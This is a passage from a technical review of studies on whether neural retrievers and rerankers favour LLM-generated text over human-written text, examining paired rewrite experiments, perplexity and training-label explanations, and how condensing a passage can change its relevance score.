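The newer experiments on these pairs test dense retrievers rather than rerankers. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 dense retrievers on 14 of the Cocktail datasets. The five trained on relevance labels preferred the LLM's text in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, though the preference was not always statistically significant. The other eight, which were general-purpose models or trained without labels, showed preferences in both directions. This suggests that training data is a cause, which the next section discusses.

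One of the general-purpose models was a retriever from the BGE family, which also includes bge-reranker-large, the reranker used in both medical studies. The retriever leaned towards human text on seven datasets and towards LLM text on the other seven. This doesn't show that bge-reranker-large is unbiased, since a retriever and a reranker can behave differently even within a family, but it is a reason not to assume that the results for MiniLM or monoT5 apply to it. None of the paired experiments described here tested bge-reranker-large.

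Huang, Bi and colleagues also checked whether length could explain the preference, since Llama 2's rewrites are often shorter than the originals (108 words against 133 on average in a set of financial questions). They lengthened the rewrites, without changing the meaning, until the originals were shorter. The retrievers trained on relevance labels still tended to rank the LLM's text higher, although the strength of the preference changed.

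Instead of Relative Δ, these results use a measure from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*. It depends only on who wrote the texts in the top k places, not on relevance labels. The argument for it is that NDCG mixes a preference for a source with success at finding relevant texts. In an invented ranking of ten texts, humans wrote six, including the top two, which have no relevance labels. The relevant LLM texts rank third and fourth, and the relevant human texts rank sixth and eighth. The LLM texts get more credit, 0.93 against 0.68, even though human texts hold more places and the highest ones.

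The objection is strongest for datasets such as MS MARCO, where many relevant texts have no label. The sign of a small effect can depend on whether the measure uses labels. On HotpotQA, for example, the retriever RetroMAE slightly favoured human text by Relative Δ at NDCG@5 but slightly favoured LLM text by the measure without labels. Missing labels are unlikely to explain the large reranker effects on SciFact, where each claim has about one relevant abstract and that abstract's rewrite has the same label.

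### A reranker whose scores barely moved

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, examined the scores themselves and found no preference. The passages came from MS MARCO and the queries from two test sets, DL19 and DL20, for which assessors had graded passages on four levels of relevance. They sampled 500 query-passage pairs per level from each test set, 4,000 in all, so that each level had equal weight. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages using the instruction that Dai, Zhou and colleagues had used. Balog and colleagues relied on the earlier human check of relevance rather than repeating it.

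RankT5, a reranker built here on an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, then scored every original and every rewrite. Rewriting made a negligible difference to the score for the vast majority of pairs. The few larger changes were distributed symmetrically between increases and decreases.

Balog and colleagues ran the same texts past an LLM judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which assigned each passage one of the four relevance levels. The rewrites did not get higher levels than the originals, and if anything got slightly more low ones, although the judge and the rewriter belong to the same model family. In a further test, Balog and colleagues took a ranking in the ideal order, according to the human grades, and had the judge assess it with either version of the text. NDCG@10 was 0.868 with rewrites and 0.883 with originals on DL19, and 0.825 and 0.818 on DL20. Neither difference was statistically significant.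 (The same judges did favour rankings made by LLMs, which is a separate matter for a later section.)

### Why ranks and scores can look so different

A result of −67% and a finding of negligible change sound incompatible, but the two describe different things. Imagine a reranker that scores rewrites 0.1 higher than their originals on average. The difference varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.2, following a bell curve. The average then lies half a standard deviation above zero, and the rewrite scores higher in 69 per cent of pairs. If one of the two versions always ranks first for its query, NDCG@1 is 0.31 for the human text and 0.69 for the LLM text, and Relative Δ is

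(0.31 − 0.69) / 0.5 = −76%

The table varies the two numbers.

| Average difference (rewrite minus original) | Standard deviation | Rewrite scores higher | Relative Δ at NDCG@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 69% | −76% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 69% | −76% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 58% | −32% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% | −200% |

How often a rewrite ranks above its original depends only on the ratio of the average score difference to its standard deviation. The two versions have nearly the same content, so little else separates their scores, and a tiny but consistent advantage decides the order. Symmetric changes have no such effect, however large, because if half the rewrites gain and half lose, each version comes first half of the time. The important part of the RankT5 finding is therefore the symmetry of the changes rather than their small size.

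The evidence for symmetry is incomplete because Balog and colleagues describe it from a plot of the score differences and give no average or win rate. Most pairs in the plot have a difference close to zero. A ranking still has to place one passage of each pair above the other, and the plot doesn't show which one. A shift of only about a fifth of a standard deviation would be enough to produce the reranker averages in *Cocktail*, around −30%, and a shift that small is hard to see by eye.

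The size of the shift matters for judging compression, where the two texts differ in more than authorship. In the vaccine example, the invented scores were 0.70 for the passage and 0.90 for the summary. An average advantage of 0.1 for LLM-written text would account for half of that gap, while an advantage of 0.01 would account for almost none of it. Either advantage could produce a Relative Δ of −76% in a test with paired texts. A large Relative Δ therefore shows that authorship can decide which of two near-identical texts ranks higher, but not that it could lift a poor summary above a good passage.

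### Other differences between the experiments

The measure may not be the whole explanation. Half of the pairs in Balog and colleagues' sample come from the two lowest relevance levels, which their binary scale treats as not relevant, whereas Relative Δ counts only relevant texts. If rewriting makes a passage's subject clearer, it could raise the scores of relevant passages and lower those of irrelevant ones, and the combined score changes would look symmetric. A breakdown by relevance level would show whether this happened.

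The rerankers differ too. RankT5 and monoT5 are both built on T5, so starting from T5 does not by itself protect against source bias. RankT5 was roughly fifty times larger than the monoT5 model in *Cocktail* and had a different training objective. But size is a doubtful explanation, because Dai, Liu and colleagues found that larger versions of a BERT retriever favoured LLM text more.

The choice of dataset may account for more. On MS MARCO's ordinary queries, monoT5's −7.8% means that rewrites took just 52% of the relevant first places, close to what Balog and colleagues found with passages from the same collection. Cocktail reports larger effects for the DL19 and DL20 queries, at −53.7% and −11.3% for monoT5 and −18.3% and −25.3% for MiniLM. DL19 has only 43 queries and DL20 only 54, so each gap corresponds to between two and nine queries. These queries also have dozens of relevant passages,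 so the top two texts are often not versions of the same passage.

The rewriter could also explain the difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash is a newer model than Llama 2, and its rewrites may be closer to the originals in whatever feature the rerankers respond to. The second round of SciFact rewrites shows how much the details of rewriting can matter even with the same model. Nobody in these studies ran RankT5 on Llama 2's rewrites, or MiniLM and monoT5 on Gemini's, so the data can't be used to separate the reranker's effect from the rewriter's.

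The paired experiments are good evidence that some rerankers favour some LLM rewrites for reasons other than relevance. The evidence is strong for MiniLM and monoT5 with the first SciFact rewrites and on average across *Cocktail*. It does not support a general correction that an evaluator could subtract from any reranker's result.

### Why BM25 behaves differently

BM25 favoured the originals in most of these tests, with an average Relative Δ of +22.0% across *Cocktail*. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested whether BM25 and similar methods have a source bias of their own. They used Llama 3 to rewrite the documents in eight datasets and, unlike the earlier studies, also used GPT-4 to rewrite the queries. They scored preference in the top 200 results from −1 (all towards LLM text) to +1 (all towards human text).

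With human-written queries, BM25 favoured human text on all eight datasets. With queries written by GPT-4, this preference shrank on every dataset and reversed slightly on three. It fell from 0.366 to 0.014 on a collection of informal forum questions, and from 0.118 to −0.016 on HotpotQA. BM25 appears to favour text whose vocabulary is closer to the query's, regardless of who wrote either.

Huang, Chen and colleagues derive this for a related method, query likelihood, which scores a document by how probable the query's words are given the document's words. Let P_Q be the frequencies of words across all queries and P_D their frequencies across a collection. The average score then satisfies

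average score ≤ −KL(P_Q ‖ P_D) + constant

where KL measures how far apart the two sets of frequencies are and the constant depends only on the queries. The ceiling is highest when documents and queries use words at the same rates. A higher ceiling does not guarantee a higher score, so the proof needs the extra assumption that documents in a collection resemble one another in their word use. The measurements support the conclusion better than the proof does. Across datasets and both kinds of query, the difference in KL between the human and LLM collections had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the preference of each of the four methods tested.

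### Pools without pairs

Other studies mix human and AI texts without pairing them, which is closer to the mix of pages on the web. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 MS MARCO queries. They then added 20 documents written by GPT-5-nano to each query's pool, one at a time. By the end, 67 per cent of the pool was AI-written, but AI documents filled 81 per cent of the top ten places under BM25 and 80 per cent under a reranker that also used GPT-5-nano. When the pool held equal numbers of human and AI documents, the figures were 68 and 76 per cent.

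BM25's results suggest an explanation other than source bias, although the pattern resembles it. BM25 does not measure fluency, and in the paired tests it mostly favoured human text. Here it favoured AI text almost as strongly as the LLM reranker did, and by the end slightly more strongly. The prompt is probably the reason, because Yu and colleagues told the model to act as a search engine optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the original pages. Each AI document also drew on several of those pages, as a compression of several passages does. An LLM judge found the correct answer in 67 per cent of the AI documents and 52 per cent of the originals, so a ranker may have placed the AI documents higher because they more often contained the correct answer.

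A second pool in the same study shows the role of content more clearly. For this pool, GPT-5-nano wrote clickbait-style documents without the original pages, then replaced facts with plausible errors. These documents again made up 67 per cent of the final pool. BM25 gave them 19 per cent of the top ten places, but the LLM reranker gave them less than 0.1 per cent, even though it used the same model that had written them.

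## Experiments on where the preference comes from

The paired experiments show that some ranking models favour LLM rewrites, but not why. Researchers have tested two explanations. The first is that a ranking model built on a language model gives higher scores to text that is easy to predict, as LLM text usually is. The second is that the preference comes from relevance labels. Passages that annotators mark as relevant tend to read more like LLM text than other passages do, so a model trained on the labels learns to score such text higher. Both could be true, since a model may learn from the labels to favour predictable text. But if predictability itself is the main cause, nearly any neural reranker should have the preference, whereas if the labels are, the preference should depend on the reranker's training data.

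### Text that is easy to predict

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text d of n tokens,

PPL(d) = exp[ −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. LLMs write by choosing likely tokens, so their text tends to score low. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Data, Not Model* (another title of the paper that tested 13 dense retrievers, described above), found lower average perplexity for Llama 2's rewrites than for the originals in all 12 collections they measured. On MS MARCO the averages were 11.1 and 15.0, and on a set of financial questions 17.8 and 31.1. The model that computed these figures was Qwen3, from a different family, so this is not just Llama finding its own phrasing familiar.

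In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether low perplexity itself raises the score a retriever gives a passage. Using Dai and colleagues' earlier prompt, they had Llama 2 rewrite passages from three collections (web pages, biomedical papers and other scientific papers) at six sampling temperatures from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, while at higher temperatures it picks less likely tokens more often, which makes the text less predictable. For each temperature and collection, three annotators compared 20 rewrites with their originals and judged at least 19 equally relevant to the query.

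Wang and colleagues then averaged the rewrites' perplexity and their retrieval scores for their queries at each temperature. They computed perplexity with BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides, and took the scores from ANCE, a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO. Temperatures with lower average perplexity had higher average scores, with correlations stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. Two other retrievers, TAS-B and Contriever, gave similar results.

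This test has the advantage of holding authorship constant while predictability changes, because an LLM wrote every text in it. But the correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. If each is calculated from six points, a correlation of exactly −0.8 would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Temperature also changes which words the model picks, including words that the passage shares with the query. By Wang and colleagues' figures, even the largest change in temperature altered the perplexity gap between rewrites and originals by less than 15 per cent, so the test covers only a small part of the difference between LLM and human text.

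### The two-stage regression

Comparing perplexity and score directly across passages would be misleading because content affects both. A research abstract is harder to predict than a casual conversation, and it's also relevant to different queries. Wang and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts perplexity but has no other connection to the score, and looked only at the part of perplexity that it shifts. Their instrument is authorship, S, which is 1 for a rewrite and 0 for an original.

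The first stage predicts perplexity from authorship:

P = β₁ · S + remainder

The second stage predicts the retriever's score R from the perplexity that the first stage predicted, β₁S, instead of the perplexity actually measured:

R = β₂ · (β₁ · S) + remainder

A negative β₂ means that lower perplexity leads to higher scores. The table gives the estimates for relevant passages, with an asterisk where p is below 0.05. BERT and RoBERTa here are retrievers built on those language models. Each retriever scores on its own scale, so the sizes of the estimates are not comparable between rows.

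| Retriever | DL19 (web) | TREC-COVID (biomedical) | SCIDOCS (scientific) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | +2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | +0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Sixteen of the 18 estimates are negative, and ten of those are statistically significant, though only one of the ten is on SCIDOCS.

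It is worth working out what the procedure computes. Authorship has only two values, so with the usual constants included the two stages reduce to a single fraction:

β₂ = (average score of rewrites − average score of originals) / (average perplexity of rewrites − average perplexity of originals)

On DL19, for example, rewriting at temperature 0 lowered perplexity by 0.44 on the scale that Wang and colleagues used, and they estimated β₂ for TAS-B at −0.81. The rewrites therefore scored about 0.36 higher (−0.44 × −0.81). That increase is the source bias itself, and β₂ is the increase divided by the change in perplexity, so testing whether β₂ differs from zero in effect tests whether rewrites and originals get different scores.

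The causal reading therefore assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity, which can't be tested with these data. Wang and colleagues state this assumption in an appendix. It fails if rewriting changes anything else that a retriever responds to. For example, a rewrite might drop an aside and so focus more on what the query asks, or replace an unusual word with the common one that people type into search engines. If half of TAS-B's 0.36 came from such changes, the true effect of perplexity would be half the estimate, but the regression results would be the same. Similarly, if LLM rewrites had longer sentences, using average sentence length instead of perplexity would yield a "causal effect" of sentence length.

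The annotators' judgements help only a little here, because two texts can be equally relevant to a person and still differ in focus or wording. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of rewriting on meaning needs more attention. The assumption cannot hold for compressed text, because a compressor is designed to change the focus of a passage.

The two positive estimates come from TREC-COVID, where RoBERTa and ANCE gave the rewrites slightly lower scores on average, although neither difference was significant. Yet in the same paper, both retrievers strongly favoured rewrites when ranking that collection, with a Relative Δ of −48.1% and −33.6% at NDCG@3. The results probably differ because TREC-COVID has about 430 relevant documents per query, and the regression averages over all of them, while NDCG@3 depends on the top three results. An average effect of perplexity can't explain a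 preference that appears only among the best matches.

### Why pretraining might matter

Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect a perplexity effect. BERT-style models first learn to fill in hidden words, and only then learn retrieval. Write L₁ for the loss on the first task and L₂ for the loss on the second. The paper proves that, for a relevant passage with token vectors d,

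∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

where every entry of K is positive and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A small change to the vectors that makes the passage more predictable then also brings it closer to the query. To a first approximation, a rewrite with lower perplexity at every token gets a higher score than its original.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the average vector of a relevant passage points in exactly the same direction as the query's, and that retrieval training preserves the link between token vectors and the words they predict. It also replaces the model's usual softmax with a simpler normalisation. The proof covers only dense retrievers that average their token vectors, and Wang and colleagues leave models that score from the opening marker for later work. The theorem does not apply to the cross-encoders described at the start, because they work from that marker and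 read the query and passage together.

### Two correlations that measure different things

Huang and colleagues looked for the perplexity effect in a much larger dataset. They used five dense retrievers trained on relevance labels and about 57.6 million query-passage pairs, normalized the scores for each query, and correlated them with perplexity. The correlations were between about −0.02 and −0.03. The sign agrees with Wang and colleagues' result, but correlations this weak mean that perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores.

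The same data could produce both correlations, −0.8 and −0.03. Suppose that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers every passage's score by 0.01, and that scores differ between passages with a standard deviation of 0.2, mostly because some match their query better than others. If we average over the same passages at each temperature, the differences between passages cancel, so the six averages fall on a straight line and their correlation with perplexity is close to −1. Across individual passages, the temperature effect is tiny compared with the differences between passages, and the correlation is about −0.02 even if perplexity depends only on temperature.

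The first correlation measures how consistently the averages move together, not how much they move. The second measures how much perplexity matters compared with everything else that affects a score, especially the passage's relevance to the query. As the earlier example of score differences showed, a tiny consistent effect can decide the order of near-identical texts, but it would rarely decide between a passage and its summary. Neither correlation compares two versions of the same passage for the same query.

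### The same retriever before and after training

If the preference came from pretraining on language, a retriever should have it before it is trained on any relevance labels. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, by Xion and Nejdl, tests this with retrievers that work reasonably well without labels. Contriever, for instance, first learns from unlabelled text by matching pieces of the same document, and is available both before and after further training on MS MARCO.

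Xion and Nejdl used the SciFact and NQ320K collections and the Llama 2 rewrites from the original source-bias experiments. When trained without labels, Contriever favoured human text, with a Relative Δ at NDCG@1 of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on NQ320K. After training on MS MARCO, it favoured LLM text, at −25.5% and −22.6%. On both collections, the rewrites' share of relevant top-ranked documents rose from 45 to 56 per cent. The paper's printed formula omits the ½ in the definition given earlier, but its Relative Δ values include it and are comparable with the earlier ones.

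The SciFact result is weak evidence by itself. On its 300 claims, the lead went from 15 in favour of the originals to 21 in favour of the rewrites, and chance could produce either lead. On the 7,830 queries of NQ320K, the corresponding leads were about 300 and 500, far too large to be due to chance. Contriever also retrieved about as well or better after training, so the reversal is not a sign that training damaged the model.

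Xion and Nejdl ran the same comparison on E5, another dense retriever, and on two versions of AugTriever, which learns from queries that a model generates. They also trained all four retrievers on the questions of each test collection, once with the human passages and once with Llama 2's rewrites of them. The table gives Relative Δ at NDCG@1 for all of these.

| Retriever | Tested on | No labels | MS MARCO | Same collection, human text | Same collection, LLM text |
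|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | SciFact | +19.9% | −25.5% | −16.5% | −57.1% |
| Contriever | NQ320K | +17.7% | −22.6% | +96.4% | −49.7% |
| E5 | SciFact | −117.2% | −37.7% | −10.0% | −16.7% |
| E5 | NQ320K | +51.0% | −17.2% | +43.7% | −5.7% |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | SciFact | −11.3% | −75.9% | +17.1% | −24.5% |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | NQ320K | −95.6% | +7.4% | +46.4% | +16.1% |
| AugTriever All | SciFact | +8.4% | −71.4% | −10.2% | −54.8% |
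| AugTriever All | NQ320K | −91.3% | −5.3% | +32.6% | −3.6% |

Results for retrievers trained without relevance labels go both ways. E5 put a relevant rewrite first for 61 SciFact claims and a relevant original first for 16, but it favoured originals on NQ320K. So a retriever can strongly prefer LLM text without being trained on relevance labels, but there is no evidence that language pretraining makes all retrievers do so.

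MS MARCO training did not shift rankings towards LLM text quite as consistently as the paper says. Seven of the eight results after training favour LLM text, but three of the eight moved towards human text compared with the untrained model. Several of these retrievers also became much worse at retrieval after training. AugTriever TQGen+, for example, found a relevant SciFact text first for about 29 claims, down from 138, so its −75.9% reflects a split of 20 to 9. Contriever's before-and-after results are the most convincing in the table because both versions retrieve competently. So does the released version of E5, whose training mix includes MS MARCO, and it favoured LLM text on both collections (−22.7% and −29.4%).

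The last two columns report the cleanest experiment in the paper. Each pair of models had the same starting point, questions and settings, and differed only in the wording of the training passages. In all eight cases, training on Llama 2's wording moved the result towards LLM text. For Contriever on NQ320K, the result went from +96.4% to −49.7%. Some of that change may come from familiarity with particular passages, since the NQ320K test questions draw on the same documents as the training questions. Still, the experiment shows that training text can create a preference for a source or reverse it.

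Xion and Nejdl also compared each relevant original with its own rewrite, which neither perplexity correlation does, and checked whether the version with the lower perplexity got the higher score. They measured perplexity by attaching BERT's word-predicting layer to the retriever's own encoder. If perplexity drove the scores, the lower-perplexity version should score higher in well over half of the pairs. The rates stayed near 50 per cent and often fell below it. On SciFact the rate was 42.2 per cent for Contriever trained without labels and 46.1 per cent after training on MS MARCO. The second figure is stronger evidence, because this version of Contriever did tend to favour the rewrites. It seems to have favoured them for some reason other than lower perplexity under its own encoder.

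The probe may measure perplexity poorly, because its word-predicting layer was trained on the encoder's vectors before retrieval training changed them. Noise in these measurements would pull the agreement towards 50 per cent. But Wang and colleagues attached the same kind of layer to trained retrievers and took the low perplexities as support for their theory. If the layer is reliable enough for that, the near-chance agreement is evidence against the theory.

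### What sets labelled passages apart

People wrote the MS MARCO passages before LLMs were in common use, so when training on them produces a preference for LLM text, the cause must be something other than LLM text in the training data. To confirm the effect on a wider set of data, Huang and colleagues retrained three retrievers on MS MARCO that had originally been trained without labels, and tested them on the 14 Cocktail datasets. They used the measure described earlier that depends only on who wrote the top five texts, where −1 means all LLM and +1 all human. Averaged over the datasets, Contriever went from about +0.02 to −0.07 and E5 from −0.02 to −0.11. SimCSE, a model for comparing sentences, went from +0.17 to −0.09. Before the retraining it favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets, and afterwards on none. Repeating the retraining with two other random seeds changed the preferences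 very little in size.

To explain the preference, Huang and colleagues compared the MS MARCO passages that annotators had marked as relevant to at least one training query with all the others. The marked passages had lower perplexity, by 0.21 standard deviations, and used slightly rarer words, by 0.05. LLM rewrites differ from human originals in the same two directions, by 0.27 and 0.15. Huang and colleagues suggest that annotators tend to choose edited text such as news articles, encyclopedia entries and product pages, while the rest of the collection includes forum posts, boilerplate and fragments. They found the same perplexity gap in every other collection where they could test for it. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, trace a learned preference for summary-like documents to a similar selection by annotators.

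These differences are small. If perplexity followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen marked passage would have lower perplexity than a randomly chosen other passage 56 per cent of the time. But a retriever trained on hundreds of thousands of queries can learn from a weak regularity, and the groups might also differ in features other than perplexity and word rarity.

To look for other possible causes without specifying them in advance, Huang and colleagues compared directions in the retrievers' vector space. They calculated the average shift from human to LLM text by subtracting each original's vector from its rewrite's vector and averaging the results. They did the same for relevant and non-relevant passages in MS MARCO. In most collections the two average shifts pointed in a similar direction, and their cosines mostly exceeded 0.11. The cosine between two random directions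 in a 768-dimensional space like this one almost always lies within 0.11 of zero. Because real retriever vectors are not spread out randomly, the researchers also ran a stricter check in which they randomly swapped original and rewrite within pairs and recomputed the alignment 1,000 times. None of the random versions aligned as strongly as the real one.

The shared direction is an average tendency across many passages and poorly predicts how any single passage shifts. On the fact-checking set FEVER, the shift for a single passage had an average cosine of only 0.15 with the overall direction, and one passage moved the opposite way. The two shifts are also not fully independent measurements, because Huang and colleagues measured both in a space shaped by relevance training. If the retriever had learned to reward some feature of LLM text, the two directions would align regardless of why it had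 learned to do so.

### Why contrastive training would pick up style

The theoretical part of the same paper explains how a difference between labelled and unlabelled passages could get into the score. Dense retrievers usually learn by contrast, with the loss given earlier for rerankers that compare one labelled positive with several negatives. The model is in effect guessing which candidate is the labelled one. By Bayes' rule, the best guess depends on how much more often a text like this turns up among positives for the query than among negatives. So the ideal score is

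s*(q, d) = log [ p_pos(d | q) / p_neg(d | q) ] + C(q)

where p_pos and p_neg are the probabilities of drawing passage d as a positive or a negative, and C depends only on the query.

Now describe each passage by its content M and its style A, where style stands for fluency, choice of words and anything else that leaves the content unchanged. The probability of a passage is the probability of its content times the probability of its style given that content. Taking the logarithm splits the score in two:

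s*(q, d) = log [ p_pos(M | q) / p_neg(M | q) ] + log [ p_pos(A | q, M) / p_neg(A | q, M) ] + C(q)

A relevance score should measure the first term. The second term is zero only if positives and negatives with the same content have the same mix of styles.

For example, suppose that among passages with equally good content, 60 per cent of the positives are polished prose but only 40 per cent of the negatives are. Polish then adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the score, and its absence subtracts the same amount. Of two passages with the same facts, the polished one scores about 0.81 higher, and the model rates it 2.25 times as likely to be the labelled passage. This improves predictions on the training data but causes errors when an LLM rewrites a rough passage, because the rewrite adds polish without making the passage more relevant.

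The final step applies only to dense retrievers, which score a passage by the product of a query vector and a passage vector. For small changes in style, the second term therefore behaves roughly like a fixed shift of the passage vector. This would explain why the shift from human to LLM text has a consistent direction.

The mathematics is sound, but the measurements don't quite match its condition. The second term depends on style differences between passages with the same content, for the same query. Huang and colleagues measured the perplexity gap between all marked passages and all others, and some of that gap could come from content. For example, people may ask more questions about subjects that edited pages cover. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this distinction in an appendix, but they don't measure the gap between passages matched for content.

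### Changing only the negatives

If the theory is right and the preference comes from a difference in style between positives and negatives, then choosing negatives with the same style as the positives should reduce it. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained BERT retrievers on MS MARCO, changing only the negatives. The table gives the average preference over the 14 datasets, on the same scale from −1 to +1.

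| Negatives used in training | Average preference |
|---|---|
| Passages labelled relevant to other queries, taken at random | −0.023 |
| The same, plus one hard negative found by search | −0.097 |
| The hard negative only | −0.109 |
| Found by search, but only among passages labelled relevant to other queries | −0.023 |

Hard negatives found by search resemble the query more closely than random ones do, and they also come from the unlabelled part of the collection. The last row is the control that separates these two differences. When Huang and colleagues kept the search but limited it to labelled passages, the average preference fell back to −0.023. The preference therefore seems to depend on which pool the negatives come from, and not much on how difficult they are.

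This is the best evidence for the training account, since it changes the supposed cause without changing the model. However, it does not show that the preference disappears completely. The average of −0.023 combines preferences in opposite directions, which partly cancel. Random labelled negatives cut the typical size of the preference, regardless of direction, by about half. On TREC-COVID, a clear preference for LLM text remained under all four settings. Huang and colleagues also point out that changing the negatives affects how much the topics overlap and how many negatives are actually relevant. They conclude that training on relevance labels plausibly contributes to source bias but is not its only cause.

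This explanation could partly account for a conflict between the results of Huang and colleagues and those of Xion and Nejdl. Huang and colleagues tested DPR, a retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and it favoured LLM text on every dataset, with an average of −0.263. Xion and Nejdl trained four retrievers on questions from the same source, and these strongly favoured human text. DPR's training included negatives found by search. Xion and Nejdl mention none, and if they used only passages belonging to other questions, their positives and negatives would have had the same style. That could explain why their retrievers did not favour LLM text, but not why they favoured human text so strongly.

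### How much is length?

Because other work had found that dense retrievers tend to favour short passages, Huang and colleagues repeated their test with new paraphrases from Qwen2.5 that were 3 to 45 per cent longer than the originals, depending on the collection. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels still favoured the LLM's version in 64 of 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, but the average preference fell by about half, from −0.10 to −0.05.

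Some of the drop may come from the change of rewriter, since Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 write differently. Among the retrained models, SimCSE and E5 kept an average preference for LLM text of between −0.05 and −0.06, while Contriever's average went to +0.01, which is no preference. Contriever showed the clearest reversal after MS MARCO training in both studies, and brevity could therefore account for a good part of its preference in the Cocktail tests. This matters for judging compression because the LLM's text is always shorter there.

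### From dense retrievers to rerankers

All the experiments in this section used dense retrievers, so applying their results to cross-encoder rerankers is an inference. The first two steps of the contrastive argument carry over because they concern the loss and the choice of negatives and assume nothing about the model's design. A cross-encoder trained on one labelled passage and several hard negatives has the same loss, and its ideal score contains the same style term. The third step does not carry over, because a cross-encoder has no separate passage vector to shift.

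It is unclear how much of the style term a real cross-encoder learns. It reads the query and passage together, so it can judge content more accurately than a dense retriever and may rely less on style. But it could also learn subtler clues, such as whether a passage is phrased like an answer to the query. Some cross-encoders are trained to imitate an LLM's rankings, and *Rank-DistiLLM* notes that these are often better than those trained on human labels. Such a reranker would take on whatever preferences the LLM has, and the habits of MS MARCO's annotators would affect it only indirectly.

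The preference of bge-reranker-large, the reranker in both medical studies, is even harder to predict. The BGE embedding model had no consistent preference, but the reranker is a separate model with its own training. Some other general-purpose embedding models had clear preferences. GTE favoured LLM text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12. Huang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose embedding models lack a consistent preference because their varied training tasks draw positives and negatives from similar text, but they did not measure this, and GTE does not fit the suggestion well.

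None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to train one cross-encoder several times, changing only the pool of negatives, and then have each version rank originals against their rewrites.

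## How condensing a passage can raise its score, whoever writes it

The rewriting experiments kept a passage's content fixed and changed who worded it. A compressor also changes the content by dropping sentences, combining passages and tailoring the result to a question. Any of these changes could raise a relevance score even if a person made them, and whether the higher score is deserved depends on the change.

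The table below shows six such changes to an invented passage, for the question "how long do hedgehogs hibernate". Each row alters the text in the row above it.

| Change | Text |
|---|---|
| Source passage | They are a common sight in gardens, and a litter usually has four or five young. Before winter the animals build a nest of leaves. They usually stay in it from November to March, though in mild years many wake and move to another nest. |
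| Off-topic sentence removed | Before winter the animals build a nest of leaves. They usually stay in it from November to March, though in mild years many wake and move to another nest. |
| Merged with a passage saying that hedgehogs spend the winter in hibernation | Before winter, hedgehogs build a nest of leaves for their hibernation. They usually stay in it from November to March, though in mild years many wake and move to another nest. |
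| Answer moved to the front | From November to March, hedgehogs are usually in hibernation, though in mild years many wake and move to another nest. They build the nest of leaves before winter. |
| Question's words repeated | How long do hedgehogs hibernate? Hedgehogs usually hibernate from November to March, though in mild years many wake and move to another nest. They build the nest of leaves before winter. |
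| Shortened | Hedgehogs usually hibernate from November to March. |
| Unsupported statement added | Hedgehogs hibernate from November to March and do not wake until spring. |

### Dropping off-topic sentences

A reader who wants to know about hibernation doesn't need the sentence about litters, so the second row should score higher without it, as long as it keeps the clause about mild years.

This kind of cut raises a passage's score with dense retrievers. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) wrote 250 questions about facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles. They had retrievers score the sentence containing the answer, first alone and then followed by other sentences from the article that mentioned neither the question's subject nor the answer. The retrievers scored the sentence higher when it was alone. Keeping only that sentence is the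 simplest form of extractive compression. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that unrelated text dilutes the evidence when a retriever encodes a whole passage as one vector.

Cross-encoders may behave differently. *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) compared pairs of texts using several ranking models, including a BERT cross-encoder and a T5 reranker that works like monoT5. A pair counts as 0 if the gap between its two scores is below the median gap between neighbouring results in the model's top ten. Otherwise, it counts as +1 if the first text scores higher and −1 if it scores lower. The average over all pairs runs from −1 to +1.

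One test added a sentence from an irrelevant document to the end of MS MARCO passages. The average was +0.24 for BERT and +0.43 for T5, in favour of the passage with the added sentence. Even for relevant passages, it was +0.13 and +0.27. Adding a sentence at the end is not the exact reverse of cutting one from the beginning, but the result suggests that a reranker may not score a passage higher for being more focused.

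### Merging passages

The merged hedgehog text is better evidence than either of its sources. The original passage never names the animal or says that staying in the nest is hibernation, and the second passage gives no dates. The merged text therefore deserves a higher score than either passage alone. As with K-COMP's pools, though, that score does not show whether the merged text is better than both passages together.

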